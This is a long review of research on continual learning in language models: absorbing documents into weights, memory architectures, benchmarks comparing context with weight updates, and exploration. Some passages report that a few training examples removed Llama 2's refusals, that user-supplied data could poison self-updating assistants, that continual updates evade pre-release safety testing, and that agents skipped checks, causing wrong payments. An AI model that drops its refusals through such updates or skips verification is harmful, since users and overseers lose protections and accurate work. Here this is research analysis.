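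With a context of 128,000 tokens, this model predicted text better than one with full attention. It also ran 2.7 times as fast, because its time per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. If it updated after every 1,000 tokens, it would make 128 updates over that context, many more than in most studies of forgetting. But better average prediction doesn't show that the model retains particular details. The last few sentences are often enough to predict the next word, so a model could score well and still lose the one line about client dinners.

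### Preparing a document in advance

*Cartridges* (2025) trains a small KV cache to stand in for the much larger one that a document would produce. The model's weights stay frozen, and the gradient updates change only the keys and values in the small cache. A company whose employees ask about the same handbook all day could train this cache overnight.

A model writes questions about the document to use as training material. Some ask for a detail, such as a name or a date. Others also require outside knowledge, such as when the companies acquired this year were founded, if the document gives only their names. Training then adjusts the small cache so that the model's answers resemble those it gives with the full document. Developers train the cache like weights but load it like a prompt. The cache saves memory on every later question, but each document needs its own training run.

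*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), from Sakana AI, replaces that training run with a second network that generates the weight change directly. The language model reads a document once, and the second network turns the activations from each layer into the two thin matrices of a LoRA module. The researchers trained this network on about 3 million texts, adjusting it whenever the language model answered differently with the module than with the text. *Doc-to-LoRA* splits a long document into pieces and joins the resulting modules, so a longer document gets a larger module.

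The table shows results for a model with 2 billion weights on 100 short passages from SQuAD, a reading test. The scores are relative to the model's score with the passage in its prompt.

| How the passage got into the weights | Relative score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 87% | 0.09 seconds |
| Distillation with 20 generated questions | 51% | 2 minutes |
| Distillation with 100 generated questions | 65% | 10.5 minutes |
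| Distillation on the test question itself | 99% | 9 seconds |

The method in the last row isn't practical, since a company doesn't know the questions in advance, but it shows that a LoRA module can hold the information needed to answer a question. On longer documents, Doc-to-LoRA reached 86% on one test and only about half of the in-context score on two others.

It also recalled a four-digit number hidden in texts of up to 40,000 tokens almost perfectly, although the model's own window holds only 8,000. But the researchers had trained that version of the second network on the same question, so it could learn to keep the number and discard everything else. In a real document, any of thousands of details might matter.

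Absorbing an irrelevant text also made the model worse at answering from what it already knew. The researchers made a module from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked the SQuAD questions without the passages. The model scored 0.096 out of 1, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in its prompt. They suspect this happened because every question in training had been about the absorbed text, so the module makes the model treat any question as if it were about that text. Adding unrelated questions to the training data might fix it.

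In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. They made modules from texts of up to 4,096 tokens and measured how often the model correctly predicted the next token, given the true text up to that point. Accuracy rose from 63.4% to 84.9% with the modules. This suggests that the approach can work on large models, but the model still got about one token in seven wrong. The test also measures only how well the model reproduces the text, and O'Neill and colleagues found that a model can often recite a fact it can't use.

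Each of these modules covers one document, so the experiments don't test a series of updates. A company with a million documents would need a million modules and some way to pick the right one, which brings back the problem of search. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine several documents in one module of fixed size. It found that generated modules for different documents point in similar directions, while modules from ordinary fine-tuning barely overlap. Merging the second network's intermediate results before it generates the module worked better than merging finished modules. But a module of fixed size must eventually lose details as documents accumulate.

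### Parts that learn at different speeds

Some designs build the transfer into the model itself. Google's Titans, which appeared at the end of 2024, contains a small memory network whose weights change as the model reads. The model computes keys and values from the text, and the memory learns to return the right value for each key. Its weights hardly change when it already returns nearly the right value, but they change more when a passage is surprising. Older material gradually fades from the memory as the model reads on.

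The expense limits stored with linear attention show why this is better than simply adding everything up. There, adding the hotel limit of 100 under the key (0.6, 0.8) to a total of (40, 60) made the taxi query return 100 instead of 40. A memory that learns from its errors first computes what it would return for the hotel key:

0.6 × 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 72

This is 28 too low, so with a step size of 1 the update adds only 28 times the key, and the total becomes (56.8, 82.4). The hotel query now returns 100, and the taxi query returns 56.8. This does less damage, but some remains because two numbers can't store three unrelated limits. Titans replaces the table with a network of several layers, which can keep more items separate.

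The largest version of Titans had only 760 million weights. After fine-tuning for a test of reasoning over long texts, it stayed above 90% accuracy at a million tokens. The memory takes the same amount of space however long the text is, but unlike an ordinary model, Titans has to compute gradients while it reads.

Google's Nested Learning (2025) distinguishes context from weights by how often each updates. Attention adapts at every token but keeps nothing once the text leaves the context window, while the feed-forward weights normally don't change after training. A prototype called Hope adds intermediate rates with a chain of feed-forward blocks. Some update after every short stretch of text and others after much longer ones, so the slow blocks can preserve what the fast ones would soon overwrite.

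In the most relevant experiment, the researchers put such blocks into a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. The model then learned Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little text online, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it largely lost the first language after reading about the second. With blocks that update at three speeds, it did nearly as well as when it had learned only one. However, the experiment tested only two languages, and the largest model built entirely on Hope had 1.3 billion weights. Gabe Goodhart, IBM's chief architect for open AI innovation, thinks that Google's results show less interference with earlier learning but don't solve forgetting.

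### Learning where to write

*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a much longer sequence of 100 successive updates to a model with 7 billion weights. For each SQuAD passage, the model selects up to ten of its 28 layers. A LoRA module in those layers is then trained on the passage and on statements that follow from it, and merged into the weights before the next passage.

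To train the model to choose layers well, the researchers tried ten choices for each passage and scored each one:

reward = accuracy on this passage − average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

A choice that scores 60% on the new passage but lowers scores on the earlier passages by an average of 25 points has a reward of 35. The software would instead keep a choice that scores 50% and lowers the earlier scores by an average of 5 points, because its reward is 45. After each round of 50 passages, the researchers trained the original model to prefer the choices with higher rewards.

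| Method | Accuracy right after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates, questions only | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary sequential updates | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| Layers chosen by the model | 35.4% | 20.5% |

The trained model did far better than one given ordinary sequential updates, which destroyed almost everything. But after 100 passages it scored 20.5%, lower than the 28.2% it scored without seeing any of them. SQuAD uses Wikipedia text, so the model already knew some of the answers, and the updates evidently damaged that knowledge too. Choosing which layers to update mainly helped the model learn each new passage. It made little difference to what the model retained, since always updating the last ten layers did almost as well.

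Results on long documents were more encouraging. The model absorbed each document in pieces of 2,048 tokens and then answered a question without the document in its prompt. It scored 42.3% on documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with 38.0% when the whole document was in its prompt. On documents up to twice as long, it scored 37.0% without the document in its prompt and 35.5% with it. The first test used only 40 documents and the second only 20, so these gaps could easily be due to chance.

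A round of training on 50 passages took about 4.3 hours, because the researchers had to train and test ten versions of the model for each passage. Once the model has learned to choose, each passage needs only one choice and one update.

### Obstacles to deployment

If every user has separate weights, a service loses much of the saving from running one model for everyone. A full copy of Llama 3 70B takes 140 gigabytes, so copies for a million users would take 140 petabytes. LoRA modules are far smaller, and a server can combine them with one shared set of weights, but they take up more space as each user accumulates them. Wang and colleagues built each update from two thin matrices, one with 32 columns and the other with 32 rows. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, one such update holds 262,144 numbers, so a hundred hold 26.2 million, more than the 16.8 million in the matrix itself.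 The service then has to merge the updates, which produces a full matrix for each user, or compress them and lose some information.

A weight change also works only in the model it was made for, so a company has to remake its modules when it switches to a better model. Devine and colleagues designed their second network so that only about a tenth of it is specific to one language model, which should make switching cheaper. Switching still requires the original documents. Engram also needs direct access to a model's weights, which Biderman says is easiest with open models.

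Users may also not want a model that changes without warning. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," Goodhart told IBM, adding that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. The changes could also be dangerous. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, ten training examples were enough to stop Llama 2 from refusing harmful requests. Users could cause something similar, by accident or on purpose, in an assistant that trains on its conversations, and strangers could do so in one that trains on their documents.

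Notes can contain bad instructions too, but someone can read a note and delete it. Removing one lesson from merged weights is much harder. The company could restore an earlier copy of the model, but it would lose everything the model had learned since. If many users share the updates, as Patel would like, one customer's private information might appear in another customer's answers. Lin gives privacy as one reason for separate models. Another is that teams often want the same task done in conflicting ways.

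Continual updates are even harder to reconcile with safety testing. Chan points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI systems assume a single model that doesn't change. A developer tests that model before release, and the results apply to every copy. Hou and colleagues note that classical research on continual learning similarly placed the learning in a training stage before deployment. If a service updated a separate model for each of a million users every night, tests done before release would not cover any of the updated models.

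The service could run a short test after each update and reject any that fail, but a short test would miss rare failures. It could also test the update procedure on many simulated users, which would show how often updates go wrong but not whether a particular user's model was affected. Updating once a month would leave time for thorough tests, but the context window and notes would have to hold a month of work.

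## Trials of context and weight updates on streams of tasks

Training an assistant on its own work costs more than saving that work as text, so a company would want to know how much the training adds. In 2026, several research groups tested this by giving models streams of related tasks and measuring what they gained from experience.

To test whether a system learns from a stream of tasks, researchers usually score its attempt at each task before letting it store the attempt or train on it. They also run the same model on the same tasks with no memory of earlier ones, because a strong model may do well without any experience, and a score that rises along the stream may just mean the later tasks are easier. Task difficulty affects both runs, so the difference between their scores comes from experience.

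Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide this difference by the largest improvement still possible:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

Suppose an expenses assistant decides 40% of claims correctly when it starts afresh each time, and 55% when it keeps its experience. Its gain is 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, or 25%. A stronger model that gets 70% right either way has a gain of zero, although the company would prefer it today.

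The tasks also need to have something in common. *AgentCL*, a test framework by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), compares ordinary streams with ones in which later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures. The ordinary streams hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones. Memory often helped only a little on them, and sometimes made the agents worse. A benchmark of unrelated tasks could therefore make any form of learning look useless.

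### Frontier models with memory

Continual Learning Bench covers six kinds of work, each with regularities that a model has to discover. In one stream, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure table and column names. Prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused, so it does better once it knows how the database works. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned is out of date.

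The table shows most of the results from June 2026, averaged over the six kinds of work.

| What the system kept | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| History with compaction (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Searchable memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
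| The model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| ACE's list of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Keeping the full history in context worked at least as well as most of the more elaborate methods. With the same model, ACE cost over three times as much as the full history and produced less than half the gain. However, these streams have only tens of tasks, and ACE is meant for experience too long to fit in the context window. More capable models didn't always learn more. Gemini 3 Flash gained clearly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet also gained more than Opus, but that difference is within the margin of error.

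Results varied widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. Claude Code achieved 65.1% of the possible improvement in sales forecasting. But the top-ranked system, Sonnet with its full history, learned almost nothing from a series of poker games, a codebase or a set of disease studies. Correlations in the disease studies seem to have misled every system. Models also tended to stick with early wrong conclusions after feedback contradicted them. When conditions changed, Sonnet retained earlier lessons best with its own notes but adapted faster with its full history.

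Stronger models have come out since June, so these scores may already understate what context can do. Asawa and colleagues also did not test any method that changes the weights, so their results don't show whether training would have done better.

### Fourteen ways for one model to adapt

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared context and weight updates directly on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They used 109 tasks from four environments: 22 faults in the Python library xarray, 21 file-management tasks in AppWorld, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to a financial database. They ran each environment's tasks as a separate stream, in five random orders.

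The model made 16 separate attempts at each task from the same starting point, and its score was its success rate on these attempts. It then learned from them and made at least one more round of attempts, which didn't count towards the score but gave the model more experience.

To learn in context, the model kept transcripts of its earlier attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens. The researchers saved either the best attempt from each round, even if it had failed, or only successes. When the space ran out, the software either dropped the oldest transcripts or stopped adding new ones. Combining these two choices gave four context policies.

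The model learned in its weights by training a LoRA module with either GRPO or SDPO. GRPO, the form of RL that Luo and colleagues also tested, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its round. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from them. SDPO is a kind of self-distillation in which the teacher is given a successful attempt, or the feedback if there is none. Each of the four context policies was used alone, with GRPO and with SDPO, and each kind of training was also used alone, which makes fourteen mechanisms.

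| | xarray | Files | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO only | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Best context policy | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| The same policy with GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

The best context policy saved only successful attempts and stopped adding them when the space was full. It raised mean success by 20.6 points, while GRPO alone raised it by 8.2. Lampinen and colleagues had found a similar advantage for context when the material was documents, and here it holds for an agent's own attempts.

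Adding GRPO to the best context policy gained only 2.2 points, which is small relative to the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. GRPO helped most with the weakest context policy, where it gained 6.3 points and improved results in all 20 streams. Adding SDPO helped with two of the policies and hurt with the other two.

It is less clear what the model learned from the transcripts. On xarray, one policy ended with only about three of the 21 earlier tasks in the window, yet it raised success from 13.4% to 35.6%. In a separate test, transcripts from each of the other environments also improved the original model's results on xarray. A transcript of a laboratory measurement contains nothing about xarray, a Python library, so some of the benefit must be more general. The model may have learned how to finish a task within the allowed number of steps, since unfinished attempts became much less common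 with context. But transcripts from other environments made the model worse at the file tasks, and this test used only one order of tasks.

### Skipped checks

The transcripts also led the model to skip steps that every new task needs. With earlier attempts in its context, it spent fewer steps looking things up, which is sensible when it already knows how the environment works. But on the last database task in one stream, it submitted its answer without running a single trial query in any of its 16 attempts, whereas the original model always ran one first.

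In another task, the model had to split a $119 electricity bill between the user and three roommates. In one attempt with transcripts, it found the bill and the roommates, requested $31.25 from each, and submitted. The correct share was $29.75. In the corresponding attempt with both transcripts and GRPO, it calculated the share correctly and read back the three requests before submitting.

GRPO restored some of this checking in all four environments, while the model still saved time on familiar lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that a transcript makes the model more likely to repeat a shortcut, and that RL can correct this when the shortcut fails on the current task. They acknowledge they haven't shown that checking caused the higher scores. On the electricity bill, all 16 attempts with GRPO succeeded, compared with 10 without it. Only 7 of the 16 GRPO attempts included a final check,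 so checking can't fully explain the improvement on that task.

The experiment also relies on repeated attempts at the same task, which aren't possible with the elections and lawsuits Patel discusses. GRPO needs several attempts so it can compare them. The context method benefited too, because the software could save the best of 16 attempts.

### When the subject or the facts change

An assistant may also move to different work or find that facts have changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on such changes, mostly with Qwen3-8B. ACE and GEPA change only the prompt. GEPA has a model rewrite its instructions and keeps the version that scores best. Four methods train the weights: ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation, GRPO, and a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The other two are Cartridges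 and a form of test-time training that resets after each input.

In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved finance accuracy by almost 40% during the finance stage, but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that ended at or above its starting score on all three tasks.

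GEPA can learn quickly because one edit to the instructions affects every answer. It forgets because it chooses edits by their score on the current subject, which doesn't measure performance on the previous one. Some of the loss may just reflect formatting, since finance answers had to be in a box and biology answers between tags, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. A company could avoid the forgetting by keeping separate instructions for each kind of work, but this would be harder if the work changed gradually, with no clear point where one kind ended.

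Another test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring up to 0.24 out of 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO improved on changed facts by 1.6 points on average and 6.2 at most, and was the only weight-training method that didn't improve on one kind of fact while getting worse on the other. Harrington and colleagues conclude that RL adapts best to changed facts.

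The evidence for that is thin. Each stage had only 50 test questions about changed facts, so 6.2 points is about three questions. Many of the Wikipedia edits changed only the formatting. When the researchers removed those and gave partial credit, self-distillation no longer lowered scores on unchanged facts, and GRPO and the method that learns from pairs both reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 without training. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model produces itself, so it can't teach the new mayor's name if the model never produces it. Its small gain may come largely from improving the model's choice among answers it could already produce.

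GRPO did badly when the reward was mostly noise. In a third test, the model trained on one year of company annual reports after another, predicting from each report whether the company's share price would rise over the next 30 days. GRPO and both prompt methods got worse at predicting later years. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy, but with 50 test reports per year, chance could easily shift a score by 7 points.

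Learning helped more consistently in the fourth test, in which an agent carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, with each action depending on the one before. On three-step chains, ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40%. Success rates still fell steeply as the chains got longer.

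### A case where weight updates won

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite of Mirtaheri's result. Qwen3-8B had to follow several rules in its instructions while another model sent up to three messages to try to make it break them, changing its approach according to what had worked. The 100 scenarios were split into five groups of 20, and Qwen3-8B learned from each group before starting the next. The first column below gives its average success on groups it hadn't yet learned from, and the second gives its success on all 100 scenarios at the end.

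| Method | New scenarios | All scenarios at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% |
| Feedback in context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ (RL) | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| PPO (RL) | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The new scenarios are the fairer test because, by the end, the model had trained on all 100 of the others. On the new ones, SDPO still more than doubled the success rate, while context made almost no difference.

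The context method had some disadvantages. Its prompt was limited to 20,000 tokens, about a quarter of what Mirtaheri's agents had for transcripts alone, and the software dropped the oldest entries to stay within the limit. The entries contained the attacks, the verdicts and written feedback, but not the model's earlier replies, so the prompt never included an example of a successful defence. Mirtaheri's best policy, by comparison, saved only successes.

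But more space might not have helped much. The rules were already in the prompt, and each scenario combined them differently, so there were few facts to carry over. The model lacked the habit of following its instructions under pressure. The feedback was, in effect, that instructions take priority over users, but reading this didn't make the model act on it. Filling the prompt with old attacks may even have weakened the model's resistance. Training could change how the model responded to any such message.

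CLaaS is also closer to real work in that the model met each scenario only once during learning. GRPO couldn't run under that condition, so the system instead stored each exchange and reused it for up to 50 updates.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the trials is probably what their tasks have in common. Context worked well when an earlier attempt contained something directly useful, such as how to call an application, but badly when the model needed a different habit. Most jobs require both reusable information and new habits, and even a useful lesson can do harm when applied to the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a code-repair experiment in which the set of learned skills was fixed, and changing only which kinds of repair could retrieve a skill determined whether it improved or lowered overall performance.

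Differences in feedback may explain why SDPO was the best method in CLaaS and the worst in Mirtaheri's trial. In CLaaS, the feedback stated a lesson that applied to every scenario. Mirtaheri's teacher was typically given a successful attempt at the same task or a count of tests passed. A teacher that already has a working answer has little need to explore, and a student that imitates it may learn to skip exploration too. Methods called SDPO can also work differently from one another. Harrington and colleagues use the name for their method that learns from pairs of answers.

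Longer streams should favour training, because a context window fills up. In Mirtaheri's trial, GRPO alone beat the best context policy only on the database tasks, which made up the longest stream. This is weak evidence, since the lead was 0.4 points and the tasks differed in other ways. On xarray, 76,000 tokens held three to six earlier tasks, depending on the policy. At that rate, a million-token window would hold about 40 to 85 tasks, or two to four months of work at one a day. A stream of 22 tasks therefore tests the effects of a small window more than the effects of working for a long time.

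All three trials that trained weights used models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Larger models tend to learn better from context, which would strengthen the case for leaving the weights alone but could also improve self-distillation, which depends on the same ability. Asawa and colleagues tested much stronger models, but only with context and notes. None of these trials has compared learning from context with weight updates on a leading model.

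### What a trial lasting months would have to show

Longer tests are becoming practical. *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates 44 workdays with 934 questions. In *SCLATE*, Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) skip the idle time between tasks, which compresses a month-long scenario into hours. They tried ten combinations of agent software and memory on ten models, and found that an added memory system doesn't reliably beat the one built into the software. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 89 professional roles, but each of its 120 sequences has only five levels.

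The six-month test of Patel's claim compares a model that keeps notes with a fresh copy. A trial of weight updates would add two more copies, one that trains its weights and one that both trains and keeps notes. All except the fresh copy would have the same budget, which would cover training and rereading long prompts. Each would get one attempt at a real task and the feedback an employee would get. That feedback might be a client's complaint three weeks later, and a simulator couldn't make it come sooner.

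The results matter most after the context window has filled. If the copy with notes keeps increasing its lead over the fresh copy, the notes still contain the information it needs. If its lead levels off while the trained copy keeps improving, the company has a good reason to pay for training. The lead would also have to last when the rules change. For example, if the taxi limit rises from 40 to 50 euros in June, an assistant should apply 50 to new claims and still use 40 for a claim from May.

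The researchers would also have to check for forgetting every month, and they would need many tasks. With 200 a month and a success rate near one half, chance alone could shift the difference between two copies by about 5 percentage points. A real improvement of 2 points a month would be too small to detect at first, but after six months it would add up to about 12 points, which would be easy to see.

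## Whether exploration and agency follow from in-context learning

A new employee who submits a small expense claim to find out whether a photographed receipt is accepted is exploring, because she acts partly to get information. Agency here means pursuing a goal over many actions and trying something else when one fails, no matter who set the goal. A model could be excellent at in-context learning without exploring or having agency, because it can draw conclusions from the text it already has without acting to influence what text it gets next.

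### Two slot machines

The simplest problem that requires exploration is the bandit, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Suppose a player can choose between two arms. One pays out 50% of the time and the other 60%, but the player doesn't know these odds.

A greedy learner tries each arm once and from then on plays whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm fails on its first try and the worse one pays. The learner then never returns to the better arm, because that arm's average is zero and the worse arm's average will always be above zero. Over the next thousand plays, the learner will get 500 payouts on average instead of 600. Both arms fail on their first try with probability 0.2 as well. The learner then picks at random until one arm pays, and stays with that one. This will be the worse arm 5 times in 11, which adds another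 9 percentage points to the risk of getting stuck on the worse arm.

Better inference alone doesn't solve the exploration problem. A Bayesian might start out thinking that every payout rate is equally likely, then try two arms once each. If the better arm fails and the other, which pays half the time, pays, she will estimate payout rates of 1/3 for the better arm and 2/3 for the other. If she always plays the arm with the higher estimate, she returns to the better arm only if the other's estimate drops below 1/3, and it will more likely settle near 1/2. Her beliefs are as accurate as the evidence allows, but she stops collecting the evidence she needs. A language model that did perfect Bayesian inference on its prompt would have the same problem if it chose actions this way.

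Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses the same beliefs differently. For each arm, the learner draws one plausible payout rate at random from its beliefs, then plays the arm with the higher draw. After one failure, the belief about a rate *x* has the density 2(1 − *x*). After one success, it has the density 2*x*, and the chance that a draw from it falls below *x* is *x*². So after the unlucky start, the chance of returning to the better arm on the next play is

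∫₀¹ 2(1 − *x*) · *x*² d*x* = 1/6

If the learner happened to play the worse arm ten more times and succeeded five times, the chance would rise to about 23%. As evidence accumulates on both arms, the draws vary less and the learner explores less. The greedy learner and the Thompson learner can keep the same four counts, the successes and failures on each arm, so memory doesn't explain the difference between them.

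### Training a network to explore

Training can produce a network that explores while its weights stay fixed. In RL² (2016), Yan Duan and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, on many bandit problems and mazes. The network's input included its previous action and reward. It played several episodes of each problem in a row, and the researchers cleared its internal state only when the problem changed. Reinforcement learning adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a problem.

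Training encourages exploration when it rewards an agent's total success across several attempts. Suppose an agent gets three attempts at a task. A cautious approach succeeds 40% of the time on each attempt. With an exploratory approach, the agent succeeds only 10% of the time on the first attempt but learns enough to succeed 80% of the time on the other two. Exploration therefore brings 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.7 successes on average, compared with 1.2 for caution, so training on the total favours it, whereas training that rewards only the current attempt favours caution at the start.

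With its weights frozen, the network played new bandits about as well as algorithms people had designed for them, although it did worse on the largest ones. In new mazes, it usually found the target faster in the second episode than in the first, but it sometimes failed to use what it had found.

DeepMind's AdA (2023) extended this approach to a transformer in a simulated three-dimensional world. In a typical task, the agent might have to discover by trial and error a hidden rule about which two objects combine to make a third. Software generated a huge variety of tasks and selected those at the edge of the agent's ability. After training, with no further gradient updates, the agent worked out unfamiliar tasks within a few trials, about as quickly as people did. Larger networks, longer memories and more varied training tasks all helped. The new tasks combined rules in new ways, but they took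 place in the same world and used the same kinds of rule. In this respect AdA resembles the group experiment of Todd and colleagues, in which the network had already learned what all groups have in common.

Algorithm distillation, from Michael Laskin and colleagues (2022), trains a transformer by imitation instead of reward. The researchers recorded ordinary RL agents improving at many related tasks, and trained the transformer to predict each next action from a history covering several episodes. They froze its weights and let it act in new tasks of the same type. Its rewards rose from one episode to the next, in some cases faster than those of the agents it had imitated. A transformer trained only on recordings of agents that had finished learning didn't improve like this.

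Rising rewards don't prove that the transformer learned a learning algorithm. In one task, the agent moves around a dark room, sees only its own position, and gets a reward on one square. A network could do well by wandering until it gets a reward and then returning to that square every time. This rule involves some exploration, but it is a shortcut suited to tasks that differ only in the location of the square. If the reward moved halfway through, a general learning algorithm would eventually search again, while the shortcut might keep returning to the old square.

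Byrnes doubts that a network can learn how to learn by imitation, and he also doubts results of this kind. He compares the imitator to someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat a difficult video game opponent, then beats it herself in two. She has learned how to beat that opponent, but not necessarily how to learn. The same objection applies to *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, a later paper about an imitator trained on heavily randomised versions of a task. A reader defended the paper to Byrnes but conceded that its main graph doesn't show whether the imitator ever did better than its teacher.

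This doubt applies less to RL² and AdA, because they are trained with reward, which can favour behaviour that appears in no recording. It is less certain how far their exploration carries over to different kinds of task.

### Language models on bandits

Language models get little of this training by default. Most text records people's conclusions but not the failed attempts that led to them, and RL usually rewards a model for succeeding at the current attempt. We might therefore expect these models to explore badly, and in early tests they did.

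Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) described bandit problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in the prompt, added the results of all earlier plays, and asked for the next choice. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, hinted that exploring was worthwhile, and included a summary, computed by an outside program, of the number of plays and average reward for each arm. In other arrangements, the models often abandoned the best arm for good after early bad luck, as a greedy learner does, or chose almost evenly among the arms to the end.

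In 2025, Thomas Schmied and colleagues found similar greediness in Google's small Gemma 2 models. The models settled early on an action that had done well and left others untried. They could often describe the right procedure but still chose greedily. RL on the models' own reasoning increased exploration, and extra reward for untried actions increased it further, but some of the greediness remained.

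Those models are out of date, and a current model could write a correct Thompson sampling program in a few lines if someone told it that it was facing a bandit problem. But nobody will tell an assistant at work that choosing between two couriers every week is a bandit problem. It has to notice for itself that one bad delivery is weak evidence against a courier and that a second try would be worth the risk.

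*Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that a model's existing associations with words also bias how it explores in context. For example, a model might give up on "Budget Haulage" after one late delivery but keep using "Reliable Freight" after several. This bias can be sensible, since real names carry some information, but it means that results with neutrally labelled options may not carry over to real choices.

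*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies the idea behind RL² to pretrained language models. Its method, LaMer, trains a model on its reward over several episodes. On Minesweeper, LaMer had a higher success rate than ordinary RL and kept more of the original model's variety of play. Variety is useful when the agent gets several attempts at the same board. If its opening move hits a mine, the agent learns where that mine is, but it would learn nothing more by opening the same way again.

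*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses a similar approach. It notes that even leading models often explored inconsistently in bandit problems without training in exploration, and it claims to be the first to show large improvements that carry over to varied, unseen tasks. If that claim holds up, a developer could train exploration once and then rely on it in context, as supporters of in-context learning hope to do with general learning ability.

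### Games without instructions

Bandit problems test whether a learner collects enough evidence about known options. In ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of Chollet's benchmark, the learner has to discover what the options do and what its goal is. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and the learner can press one of a few keys, undo a move, or click on a square. The prompt contains an instruction to play a game and win it, but no explanation of what winning involves. Later levels require the learner to combine what it learned in earlier ones, and the designers accepted a level only if random play would solve it at most about once in 10,000 attempts.

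For each level, the score compares the number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at about five times the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as people, would score 6.7%.

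Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, scored 0.50% by the figures ARC Prize revised in April. People can solve all the games in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, but a typical person might not complete them all. For the easier public games, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

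The next models that spring did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 replays, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By autumn, several models could play the games almost perfectly, but others still could not, even though they were good at inferring rules from examples. The table uses ARC Prize's *Results* to compare scores on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 with scores on the games.

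| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (examples given) | ARC-AGI-3 (rules found by acting) |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.2% | 96.37% |

If exploration came automatically with the ability to learn from examples, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 should have had similar scores on the games. But the games are also much longer than the puzzles, and the models may not have had the same access to the history of their play. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that its results can come from either of two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each new screen to the model, carries out its action, and decides how much of the history the model sees.

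### How much a model could remember

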